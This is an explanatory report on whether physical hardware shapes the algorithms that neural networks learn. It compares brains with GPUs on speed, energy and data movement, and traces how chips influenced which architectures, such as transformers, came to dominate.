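# Does Hardware Shape the Cognitive Strategies That AI Systems Learn?

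## Substrate, strategy and the routes between them

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn tasks from examples. Most run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once. Brains also learn, but their tissue is slower than a chip, more energy-efficient and laid out quite differently. Cognitive scientists have long asked whether such physical differences affect how a system solves a problem. The question has become a practical one in interpretability, the effort to work out which algorithms and representations a trained network contains.

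Suppose two learners get the same task and the same examples, and differ only in their hardware. If both end up answering correctly, have they found the same algorithm?

### Substrate, architecture, strategy and behaviour

The substrate is the physical system that carries out a computation, such as neural tissue or a graphics processor. The architecture is the plan of a network's layers, connections and operations, which designers fix before training. A cognitive strategy is the algorithm a trained system uses for a task, and its behaviour is the answers it gives. The same behaviour can come from different strategies, as when one child counts on her fingers to find that seven and five make twelve and another remembers the sum.

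The usual way to distinguish these comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it follows a particular procedure, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying when a column passes nine, though it could also use binary. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as gears or silicon. The levels constrain each other, and He and colleagues note that knowing the physical system narrows down which algorithms it could be running. The issue here is how much it narrows them down.

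Some odd behaviour has nothing to do with the lowest level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. This explanation depends on the model having learned to predict text and doesn't involve the chips.

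Neural networks fit Marr's scheme a little awkwardly. The psychologists Allen Newell and John Anderson had already wanted to split his middle level into the algorithm and the cognitive architecture that runs it, and Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Researchers also disagree about what belongs at each level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that places the learning algorithm at the middle level and the network's architecture at the bottom. That scheme works for describing how a network learns, but the same paper points out that, without interpretation, almost all one can say about a trained network at the algorithmic level is that its algorithm is "run the network". Researchers have to work out the network's strategy from its arithmetic.

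The word substrate is also used more broadly. MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), an AI safety project, applies it to the whole programmable environment in which a system runs, including both the network's architecture and the chip below it. This suits the project's aim of catching any change underneath a system that might break a safety method. It is too broad for the present question, because architecture clearly affects what networks learn. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give the example of networks that had to memorise arbitrary sequences. Plain recurrent networks, which carry a running internal state from step to step, learned to hold the items in separate internal slots. Recurrent networks with an external memory learned to keep track of position instead, much as the hippocampus does. If architecture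 counted as substrate, the answer to the opening question would be yes without any evidence about chips. This report therefore uses substrate to mean only the physical system.

### How a transformer learns and runs

Most of the evidence concerns language models, and most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention adds to every token's vector a mixture of information from the tokens before it, weighted toward those whose vectors match best. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

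A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one new token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the layers again.

The matrices in the layers hold the model's weights, or parameters, billions of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them. At each position in a training text the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next, and the error at that position is −log p, which is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows as p shrinks. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how the average error L would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

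θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes that backpropagation computes, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this update over an enormous quantity of text makes the model good at prediction. Nobody writes a strategy for arithmetic or grammar into the model, so whatever strategy it has is a by-product of many small steps downhill.

Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each new token goes back in as input, so later passes can build on what earlier passes produced. Ku and colleagues say this helps by giving the model extra information to condition on and extra computation over the input.

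### What hardware makes possible and what it makes cheap

Nothing about a GPU rules out a brain-like algorithm. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one can build a universal computer, which takes a coded description of any other computing machine and reproduces its output. Other models of computation are equivalent, and the review *Quantum Computing* calls this the fundamental result of computer science. The more general Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Turing defined, can carry out every effective computation, meaning roughly anything that a definite step-by-step method can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that writers on the mind often misunderstand the thesis.

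The thesis does not cover how long a computation takes. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) distinguishes it from a stronger, "extended" thesis, on which an ordinary computer can do anything efficiently computable in a number of steps that grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size. Quantum computers probably violate the extended thesis, since they offer exponential speed-ups for a few classes of problem. Even where it holds, devices can differ greatly in speed. If one device needs n steps to process n items and another needs n², both count as efficient, but on a million items the second takes a million times as many steps.

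Leaving aside philosophers who doubt that an algorithm can be separated from its physical material, hardware very often determines which computations are efficient but seldom which are possible. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish physical details that serve a computation from those that constrain it. The way a manufacturer dopes silicon with impurities is vital to a working chip, but it serves every program equally. Finite memory constrains computation because some programs don't fit.

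Universality also does not establish which strategies a network will learn. Training determines that, and a network may never learn a strategy that its chip could run.

### Why ordinary training ignores energy

Gradient descent lowers only L, the prediction error. Its formula has no term for time, electricity or heat. Two settings of the weights that make the same predictions have the same error, even if one requires more work from the chip.

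The chip does nearly the same work per pass whether a network has memorised its answers or works them out. Multiplying one token's vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, whatever the weight's value. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook on running models on AI chips, adds this up for a whole transformer. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because the backward calculation of the slopes adds another 4. For a model with 16 billion parameters, that is roughly 32 billion operations per token to run and 96 billion to train. Attention adds a term that depends on the length of the text. In training, this term dominates only when the text is more than about eight times as long as the vectors are wide,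 or around 64,000 tokens for a large model. All these counts follow from the shapes of the matrices.

"About the same" needs a qualification, because the values of the weights can affect how long a matrix multiplication takes. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) timed matrix multiplications on an Nvidia B300 chip, changing only the stored weights. Setting all the weights to zero cut the time by 21% for one large multiplication and by 39% for a grouped version. Earlier work that they review found that changing the values could shift a chip's power draw by nearly 40%, and by 67% in one comparison of random with fixed numbers. The most likely reason is that similar numbers flip fewer bits inside the chip, though Tao and colleagues did not isolate the cause. All-zero weights are useless in a real model, and differences between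 realistic sets of weights were far smaller, with normally and uniformly distributed random values coming within about 5% of each other. The variation doesn't enter L, so gradient descent can't act on it.

A model uses more computation when it runs more passes, so writing a long chain of thought takes more computation than answering at once. A developer who penalises length in training is therefore penalising a real difference in computation, but including that penalty is a choice about the training objective.

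Evolution worked under different constraints, because an animal has to find the calories its nervous system burns. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* treats metabolic energy as a common measure of what it takes to build, run and carry neural tissue, and argues that the balance between energy use and performance has shaped how nervous systems evolved. Energy scarcity can also change neural coding within an animal's lifetime. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted mice's food for two to three weeks, until they were at 85% of their normal weight. Neurons in the visual cortex kept firing at the same rate but used 29% less energy on the incoming currents that drive the firing. This saving made the neurons'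 tuning to the orientation of lines 32% broader, and the mice got worse at fine visual discrimination. Restoring leptin, a hormone that signals fat reserves, restored the precision.

A chip that runs short of power slows down, whereas the hungry cortex became less precise. When Tao and colleagues pushed B300s to their power limit, the typical clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and throughput fell with it. A network on such a chip gives the same answers later, and its weights do not adapt to the delay.

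The evolutionary half of this contrast is less certain than it sounds, because an efficient trait may have arisen for some other reason. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (2019) reports that certain synapses transmit the most information per unit of energy, but says this efficiency "could be a happy coincidence". Comparing related species might settle the question.

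If ordinary training doesn't depend on the chip, swapping one GPU for another should change little. The closest thing to a direct test, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), supports this. It reports replicating training runs between every pair of three GPU models, the largest with nearly three times as many cores as the smallest, but doing so required deliberate control of small differences in the chips' arithmetic. Without that control, the differences grow. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs on a CPU matched exactly after the researchers fixed every source of randomness, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed on a significant number of predictions. This noise acts much like a new random start. It could change which strategy a network learns, but there is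 no obvious reason for it to favour one over another.

Pietrowski and Gajda (2021), in *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks*, claimed a systematic effect, with a network learning better on a GPU than on a conventional processor. They retracted the paper after the difference failed to appear with a second software library, and attributed the original result to a probable bug in the first library. All of these comparisons are between digital chips doing the same calculations, so they provide little evidence about devices that compute in some other way.

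### Four routes from hardware to strategy

Hardware can therefore shape strategies only by a route other than plain gradient descent on a fixed network. There are four candidates.

The most familiar route is through human designers, who choose architectures that run well on the chips they have. Doubling the width of two square matrices means eight times as much arithmetic to multiply them but only four times as much data to move, so large matrix multiplications keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. *How To Scale Your Model* says this is a large part of why current architectures consist mostly of matrix multiplication. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the general phenomenon the hardware lottery, meaning that an idea's success depends on the available hardware as well as on its merit. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) extends the argument to backpropagation, which suits matrix-multiplying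 chips better than most biologically plausible learning rules do.

Hardware can also shape a strategy when the search for solutions uses the device itself or measurements of the resources it consumes. If a search procedure tries each candidate solution on a physical device and keeps the ones that work, it can exploit anything the device does, including effects its makers never intended. If it times each candidate on a real chip, it can reject the slow ones. The question of whether hardware shapes strategy matters most for computers that use light, fluids or living cells, where, according to the review *Beyond Silicon* (2026), device physics determines which operations take few resources and which noise is unavoidable.

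Designers can also add a term for a hardware constraint to the training objective, L. Large models often use a mixture of experts, in which a small learned router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, say 4 out of 128. If most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck, so designers add a penalty for uneven traffic. Training uses the penalty formula rather than the actual load on the chips, so the penalty can fall without the load becoming more even. Tao and colleagues describe a failure they call Token Gerrymandering, in which the penalty falls while the real imbalance gets worse. They show it with a worked example and a single training run.

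A penalty of this kind can change which algorithm a network learns, at least in a toy task. Whittington and Dorrell discuss one with four data points in two classes. In two of the three input dimensions, no straight line separates the classes (the XOR problem), but the third dimension separates them by a gap Δ. When Δ is large, a small network learns to use the third dimension, with two hidden neurons. When Δ is small, it ignores that dimension and gives each data point its own neuron. The researchers who devised the task argued that the network ends up with whichever solution gradient descent learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell derive the same switch from the energy each solution requires. The example shows that an energy penalty can select an algorithm, but because both accounts predict the switch, it doesn't show whether energy was the cause in the original networks.

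The "energy" here is a mathematical stand-in, a penalty on neural activity and connection strength. Machine learning has long used similar penalties, called regularisation, mainly to stop networks from fitting noise. A GPU imposes no such penalty, since multiplying by a large weight takes the same single operation as multiplying by a small one. When a regularised network ends up looking brain-like, the resemblance comes from the penalty rather than the hardware.

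Finally, the shape of the architecture limits what one pass can compute. A transformer with 64 layers has 64 rounds of processing to produce its next token. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model has to use a shortcut or write out intermediate results as text. Processing many items in parallel can also cause errors, because the model can mix up features that several items share. Ku and colleagues report that models that process images easily find a target that one feature sets apart, but do worse as distractors increase if the target is defined by a combination of features, such as the one red square among red circles and blue squares. People show the same pattern.

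The network's architecture sets this limit. The same 64 layers would allow the same 64 rounds on a laptop or on paper. Evidence that transformers tend to learn shallow, parallel strategies is therefore evidence about an architecture, and it bears on hardware only to the extent that people chose that architecture because of the chips.

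## Brains and chips compared on speed, energy and data movement

If hardware pushes brains and artificial networks toward different strategies, it does so by making different operations fast or energy-efficient. Chips are roughly a million times faster than brains, but both use a lot of energy to move information.

The table compares a human brain with an Nvidia B300, an AI accelerator introduced in 2025. Most of the chip figures are Nvidia's own specifications. The counts of neurons and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) come from AIPS's *Why brains are so energy hungry*, and the figure for neural noise comes from Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*.

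| | Human brain | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | Usually a few spikes a second or fewer per neuron, a few hundred at most | 1 to 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Parallel units | 86 billion neurons, over 100 trillion synapses | About 20,000 general arithmetic cores and 640 larger matrix units |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 1,400 watts |
| Where memory sits | In the synapses, which also do the computing | Mostly in 288 gigabytes of memory beside the processor, read at up to 8 terabytes a second |
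| Precision and noise | Signals vary by a few percent, so about 1 part in 100 at best | Number formats from 4 to 64 bits, with almost no random error |
| Moving information against computing with it | About 35 times the energy, over the whole human cortex | About 64,000 times the energy, for one addition on numbers fetched from main memory |

A neuron can fire a few hundred times a second, but its energy supply keeps the average far lower. Reversing the ion flows of one spike in human cortex takes roughly 2.2 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. After its other energy uses, the cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute left for spikes. Shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, that is enough for about one spike per neuron every six seconds. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*,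 assumed a much higher average of four spikes a second for rat cortex, though even at that rate most neurons are silent at any given moment. They also reported that spikes take less energy than researchers used to think, so the human figure may be too low.

Brain tissue still uses a lot of energy for its weight. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses a fifth of the body's energy, and that in infants the share of energy is closer to half.

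How much brains and chips differ in precision depends on what the chip is running. Nautilus says neural signals are millions of times less precise than a computer's, which is fair for a computer doing accounts. But developers often run AI models in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is coarser than one part in a hundred. The remaining difference is noise. A chip that multiplies the same two 4-bit numbers gets the same product every time, while a neuron that receives the same input twice may respond differently. Analogue devices in general have this problem, and *Beyond Silicon* notes that heat and imperfect materials often keep their effective precision below that of 32-bit arithmetic. Digital chips are therefore suited to long chains of exact steps, while brains have to average over many neurons or use methods that tolerate errors.

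In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue from differences like these that algorithms do well when they exploit their device's strengths, as in Hooker's hardware lottery. The differences they single out are signal-to-noise ratio, update speed and the number of spatial dimensions a device can be built in. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose special-purpose chips ran an algorithm that few people would call brain-like. The paper is an opinion piece by engineering physicists and contains no experiment. People also chose Deep Blue's algorithm, so the example is weak evidence about what a network would learn on its own.

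### Moving information and computing with it

In 2021, the neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated how much energy the human cortex uses for computation and for communication. Computation meant roughly a neuron's work in combining its inputs, and communication meant the spikes that travel along its output fibre and the release of neurotransmitter at the far end. Of the 20 watts usually quoted for the brain, they assigned only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to communication, 35 times as much. Lavdevant and colleagues use this result to imagine how intelligence might have evolved in creatures that signal with laser light. Laser light carries information over long distances far more efficiently than nerve fibres, so such creatures would have less reason to keep their wiring short.

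The figure of 35 depends heavily on which processes count as computation and which as communication. Howarth and colleagues divided the signalling energy of rat cortex by cellular process and found that receptors on the receiving side of synapses used 50%. Spikes used 21%, keeping resting neurons electrically charged used 20%, and releasing and recycling transmitter used 9%. Someone who counted everything on the receiving side as computation would conclude that computation uses more energy than communication. The two estimates also differ in scope, because Howarth and colleagues modelled only grey matter and left out the long-distance nerve fibres of the white matter.

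These energy budgets have also changed substantially as measurements improved. An earlier version of the rat budget attributed 47% of the energy to spikes. It relied on data from the squid's giant nerve fibre, where sodium ions flow in while potassium ions flow out, so the cell moves about four times as many sodium ions as the voltage change requires. In mammalian cortical neurons, the excess turned out to be only 24%. This correction more than halved the share for spikes. The claim that communication uses a large share of the brain's energy is therefore fairly safe, but the ratio of 35 comes from one accounting scheme.

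The measurements for chips are more direct. In 2014 the electrical engineer Mark Horowitz published figures that computer architects still quote. Adding two 32-bit integers took about 0.1 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and a read from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites later figures from Dally and colleagues of about 0.02 picojoules for the addition and 1,300 for fetching the numbers, a ratio of roughly 64,000. The energy needed for addition had fallen to about a fifth of Horowitz's figure, while the energy needed to read main memory had hardly improved.

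Current accelerators narrow this gap by placing stacked memory right beside the processor. Reading from it takes about 4 picojoules per bit, or roughly 130 for a 32-bit number. This is a tenth of the older figure but still thousands of times the energy of the addition.

The figures of 64,000 for chips and 35 for the cortex measure different things, so they don't show that chips are nearly 2,000 times worse at communication. The chip figure compares one fetch with one addition, but in practice a program fetches a number once and uses it many times. At 4 picojoules per bit, a B300 reading its memory at full speed would use about 250 watts on those reads, less than a fifth of the chip's maximum. Levy and Calvert's figure is for a whole working cortex, which evolution has had time to make more efficient.

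The main difference between brains and conventional chips is where they keep memory. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. A conventional chip stores a network's weights apart from its arithmetic units and has to move them there each time it uses them, which is known as the von Neumann bottleneck. *Beyond Silicon* attributes much of the energy and running time of neural networks on such chips to this data movement, which also affects which models designers choose to build.

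Brains limit how much wiring they need. *Making BREAD* describes dense connections between nearby neurons and sparse ones between distant regions, packed into three dimensions, whereas a chip is mostly flat. Any two neurons are still only a few connections apart. White matter makes up about half the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, because its insulated fibres have few of the channels through which ions leak. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, may also reduce communication. If a branch can do some processing, the neuron has less to send elsewhere. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial neurons similar branches for the same reason.

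So keeping data close to where it is needed saves energy in both brains and chips. Brains do this by growing short fibres, and chips do it by reusing data they have just fetched.

### The hundred-step argument

The speed difference has a more specific implication for algorithms, which the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, then

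500 ms ÷ 5 ms per step = 100 steps.

A chain of dependent operations in that half-second cannot be much longer than a hundred steps, however many neurons take part. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, noted that the best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general.

An ordinary computer runs an interpreter, which reads stored instructions one after another and carries them out. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, argued that an interpreter built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude, so the brain must hold its knowledge directly in its connections. One neuron also cannot send another a complicated message in the time available. Feldman estimated the information rate at 100 spikes a second to be about five bits, enough for one letter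 of the alphabet.

Feldman added a limit on the number of neurons an algorithm can use. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. An algorithm with a separate detector for the line between every pair of points on the retina would need about a million squared, or 10¹², detectors, but the brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons. A vision algorithm can therefore fit within a hundred steps and still need more neurons than the brain has.

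Feldman and colleagues use the Necker cube to illustrate a computation that suits slow neurons. The cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see as facing first one way and then the other. When it flips, a viewer's judgement about the depth of every corner changes at once. Their model has 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the orientation of a corner, some represent which of two corners is nearer, and two represent the cube as a whole. Compatible units excite each other and conflicting units inhibit each other, so activity spreads until one consistent set dominates. No step depends on a long chain of earlier ones. The slowness of neurons inspired the algorithm, but the researchers ran it as a program on conventional computers.

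Later work on the visual system suggests that a hundred steps is a high estimate. Panzeri et al. (2001) give 10 to 20 milliseconds for each stage of visual processing, based on when neurons in successive areas begin responding to an image. Half a second therefore allows 25 to 50 stages. Signals take about 60 milliseconds to get from the first visual area of the cortex to the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. Each stage involves more than one step, though, and Panzeri et al. found that local feedback loops can help if an area has at least 15 milliseconds for processing.

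Large transformers have a similar number of stages. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 61. The match is striking because the parts of a chip switch about a million times faster than neurons, but it probably depends partly on how steps are counted. Each layer performs several operations in sequence, so 126 layers could easily be 500 or 1,000 dependent steps. A language model can also run many passes, just as a person can think for longer than half a second. A minute of thought allows about 12,000 neural steps.

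The chip's speed doesn't allow a million times as many layers, because the chip uses much of that speed to make up for having too few parts. A brain has a separate piece of tissue for every connection, whereas a chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a large network has weights, so it must work through the weights in turn. A model with 16 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, fills 32 gigabytes. A B300 reading 8 terabytes a second needs 4 milliseconds to read them all once, about the length of one neural step. Operators get around this by processing many users' text together, so that the chip does more calculations with each weight it reads from memory, but this doesn't make any single user's pass much faster.

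Some people further conclude from the hundred-step rule that human thinking must consist largely of stored answers. A programmer who needed real-time results from a hundred billion processors running at 100 cycles a second would save earlier results and look them up whenever possible. Recognising a face and finishing a familiar phrase seem to work this way. The game of Twenty Questions does too, since a player can think of any one of about a million things within a few seconds. A serial search through a million items at 5 milliseconds each would take 83 minutes, so the brain must retrieve its memories more directly.

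The argument for fast lookup is good, but it doesn't show that most thinking is lookup. The rule limits the depth of a quick computation, but billions of neurons working in parallel can still do a great deal of fresh computation in a hundred steps. The Necker cube model, for example, works out its answer each time instead of retrieving it. Reliance on stored answers doesn't require slow parts either, since language models on fast chips also memorise large amounts of text.

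### How much computing does a brain do?

Judging whether brains are more efficient than chips requires knowing how much computing the brain does on its 20 watts. Nobody has measured this, partly because researchers don't agree on what to count. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) notes that the relevant unit might be the whole cell, the synapse or even a single receptor, and offers its own estimates only as illustrations.

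The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the synapses. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and suppose that it takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce what matters about each spike's arrival. Multiplying these together gives

10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second.

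Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer performing 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second could match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it would need more than 10²¹. These estimates don't imply that neurons perform anything like floating-point arithmetic.

A B300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, which puts one chip near the middle of the synapse-based range. At 1,400 watts, it does about 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts would be about 28 times as efficient. At the top of the range, the brain would be about 2,800 times as efficient, and at the bottom, the chip would be three or four times as efficient as the brain. If 4-bit arithmetic is good enough, the chip's efficiency is six times higher in every case. Without an agreed measure of the work done, the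 brain's 20 watts can't prove that it is more efficient, though people often cite the figure as proof.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, made a bolder claim in *Brain Efficiency*, a long 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. Cannell argued that the brain is close to the best that physics permits for its size and speed. The natural starting point is Landauer's limit, the least heat that a device must release when it erases one bit:

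E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell argues that no useful machine can run at this minimum, because thermal motion would keep corrupting its bits. Reliable switching takes tens of times more energy. An analogue multiplication, like the kind a synapse performs, takes even more, because it gets its precision from averaging over many charged particles. Sending a signal along a wire also uses energy for every nanometre of the wire's length. After adding up these energy requirements, Cannell found that the brain has little room for improvement.

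If brains were near the limit, other energy-limited systems would have few alternatives to a brain-like design and might end up with brain-like strategies.

Critics disputed several of the steps. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that the energy a wire loses per nanometre depends on its resistance, capacitance and voltage, and isn't fixed by a law of nature. Coaxial cables and optical fibres already carry signals with far smaller losses. Others replied that a machine may need a high energy barrier to hold a bit securely, but doesn't have to turn that energy into heat at every operation. Another reply is that the brain is efficient, but that this doesn't settle much because an efficient device can still be slow. Silicon chips handle roughly ten thousand times as much power per unit of volume as brain tissue, so they could run the same algorithm much faster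 if someone were willing to pay for the electricity and cooling.

Measurements of real neurons don't settle the dispute by themselves. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a finding that a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each bit it processes. This is some 17 million times Landauer's limit, though the article describes it as much better than a modern computer. Levy and Calvert estimate that human neurons use about 10⁸ times the limit. Both figures are compatible with Cannell's argument that Landauer's limit is the wrong floor for reliable machines. One can even place the brain exactly at the limit by counting each movement of a single proton inside an ion channel as a logical operation, which gives the cortex more than 10²¹ operations a second. That count is of little use unless each movement contributes to thinking, and there is no good evidence that it does.

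The critics have the stronger argument about physical limits, because cables with lower losses exist. But Cannell is still right on the more modest point that, in both brains and chips, bits that are reliable, fast and can be sent over a distance take far more energy than the textbook minimum.

### Energy per answer and data per learner

Energy per task is a more practical comparison. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. This is about 860 joules, or what a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a question would take a person ten minutes, the brain alone would use 12,000 joules, so the model would use less energy than the person, but it would use more on a question the person could answer at once.

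A model uses more energy when it reasons for longer. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, it performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A B300 running at its peak rate would use about 1,100 joules for this, but chips generating text usually run well below their peak, so the actual energy use would be several times higher. Agents that work for hours use many times more. The ratio of human to machine energy therefore varies between tasks, and either can use less, depending on how long each takes to think.

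Children and language models also differ in how much language they learn from. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

Training the model took nearly 10,000 times as much energy as a child's brain uses in 13 years because the model processed far more text, even though the chips used less energy per word. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time for the training run, on chips rated at 700 watts. This comes to about 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, or 5 joules per token. A brain running at 20 watts for 13 years uses about 8 × 10⁹ joules, which is around 80 joules per word if we divide it by 100 million words.

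The comparison is crude in several ways. During those years, a child's brain is also seeing, moving and keeping a body alive. Children learn words from people who respond to them, in a world they can see and touch, and with a nervous system already shaped by evolution. The model learned many languages, computer code and far more facts than any 13-year-old knows. Even after adjusting for these differences, the factor of 100,000 would not be a fact about chips, because how much a learner gets from each example depends on its learning rule, its starting point and what it is trying to predict. If someone found a learning method that needed only as many words as a child hears, a GPU could presumably run it.

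Hardware may still have some influence here, through its effect on the people who design learning methods. A brain has to learn from a single stream of experience as it happens, while a chip can process thousands of unrelated texts at once and average what it learns from them. When data and computation are plentiful, developers have less reason to look for a method that needs little of either.

### What each substrate makes cheap

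A brain can easily support a huge number of connections. Feldman and colleagues thought connectivity was a more serious obstacle for engineers than speed, because each neuron can connect to thousands of others, while an output on a 1987 chip rarely fed as many as six. A brain can also easily keep most of its neurons silent. But long chains of dependent steps take it a long time, exact arithmetic is hard to get from noisy parts, and every long-distance signal uses energy. One brain can't copy its synapses into another, so each person has to learn to read from the beginning.

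Chips can easily repeat a calculation exactly, and a trained network is easy to copy onto another machine. Serial steps take very little time once the data is at hand. Large matrix multiplications take little time and energy per operation, whereas calculations that jump around in memory, or use each stored number only once, take much more. Skipping the parts of a calculation that don't matter can save less than expected, because the hardware works best on large regular blocks.

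From these lists one could guess that brains would favour shallow, parallel methods that rely heavily on recall, and that chips would favour deep, exact ones. The guess about chips fits Deep Blue quite well but fits transformers badly, since transformers have about as many layers as a brain has steps in half a second, and they are good at many things that people find easy.

You can't tell which algorithm a system uses from its efficiency. A trained network uses the same strategy when it runs on a chip that needs half the energy, and two systems can use the same amount of energy while solving a problem in unrelated ways. To find out whether scarcity shapes a strategy, researchers have to impose it during training and then examine how the trained system works. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* reports such an experiment on small simulated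 networks. When trained to save energy, the networks learned to predict their upcoming input and inhibit it.

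## How chips decide which architectures get trained

How long a calculation runs doesn't affect the updates gradient descent makes, but network designers have to consider it. They train on the chips they can get, and an architecture that leaves most of a chip idle uses more of the budget. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas have often won because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better than the alternatives.

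Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963 and its use on deep convolutional networks, a design for images, to 1989. The approach took about three decades to win wide acceptance. Ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and fetched data through a single narrow channel, which made the matrix multiplications in a many-layered network impractically slow. GPUs, which manufacturers built for video games, happened to be good at this arithmetic, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

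This history shows that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for a long time. It doesn't show a worse idea winning, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other machines. Software also matters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the GPU's lead mainly to CUDA, Nvidia's mature programming system, and notes that the lead persists even where rival chips have equal or better specifications.

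### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

Before transformers appeared in 2017, the usual networks for language were recurrent. They read a text one token at a time and update their running state, the vector h, with every token x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

To get the state at token 4,000, the chip must first compute the 3,999 states before it, in order. It can process several hundred texts in parallel, which gives it more work at each step, but it must still do the 4,000 steps one after another.

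A transformer has no such chain in training, because the whole text already exists. A token's new vector in each layer depends only on vectors from the layer below, so the chip can compute all 4,000 positions together in a few large matrix multiplications. It does this once per layer, whether the text has 40 tokens or 4,000. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason why transformers became dominant so quickly.

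They also found a way around the obstacle, which is to guess all the states at once, check how far each is from the value the recurrence requires, and correct them together. Calculating each correction involves another recurrence, but this one is linear, so a chip can combine its steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each correction takes about 12 rounds of combining instead of 4,096 steps, and three corrections were enough for the networks they tested. The method ran up to 665 times faster than going token by token.

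Danieli and colleagues could then train recurrent networks with about 7 billion parameters and compare them with a transformer of similar size. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would match the model's uncertainty about the next token. Lower is better. The two recurrent networks scored 9.16 and 9.19, and the transformer scored 9.55. Slow training probably explains why recurrent networks fell out of use, since at this size they predicted text slightly better than the transformer.

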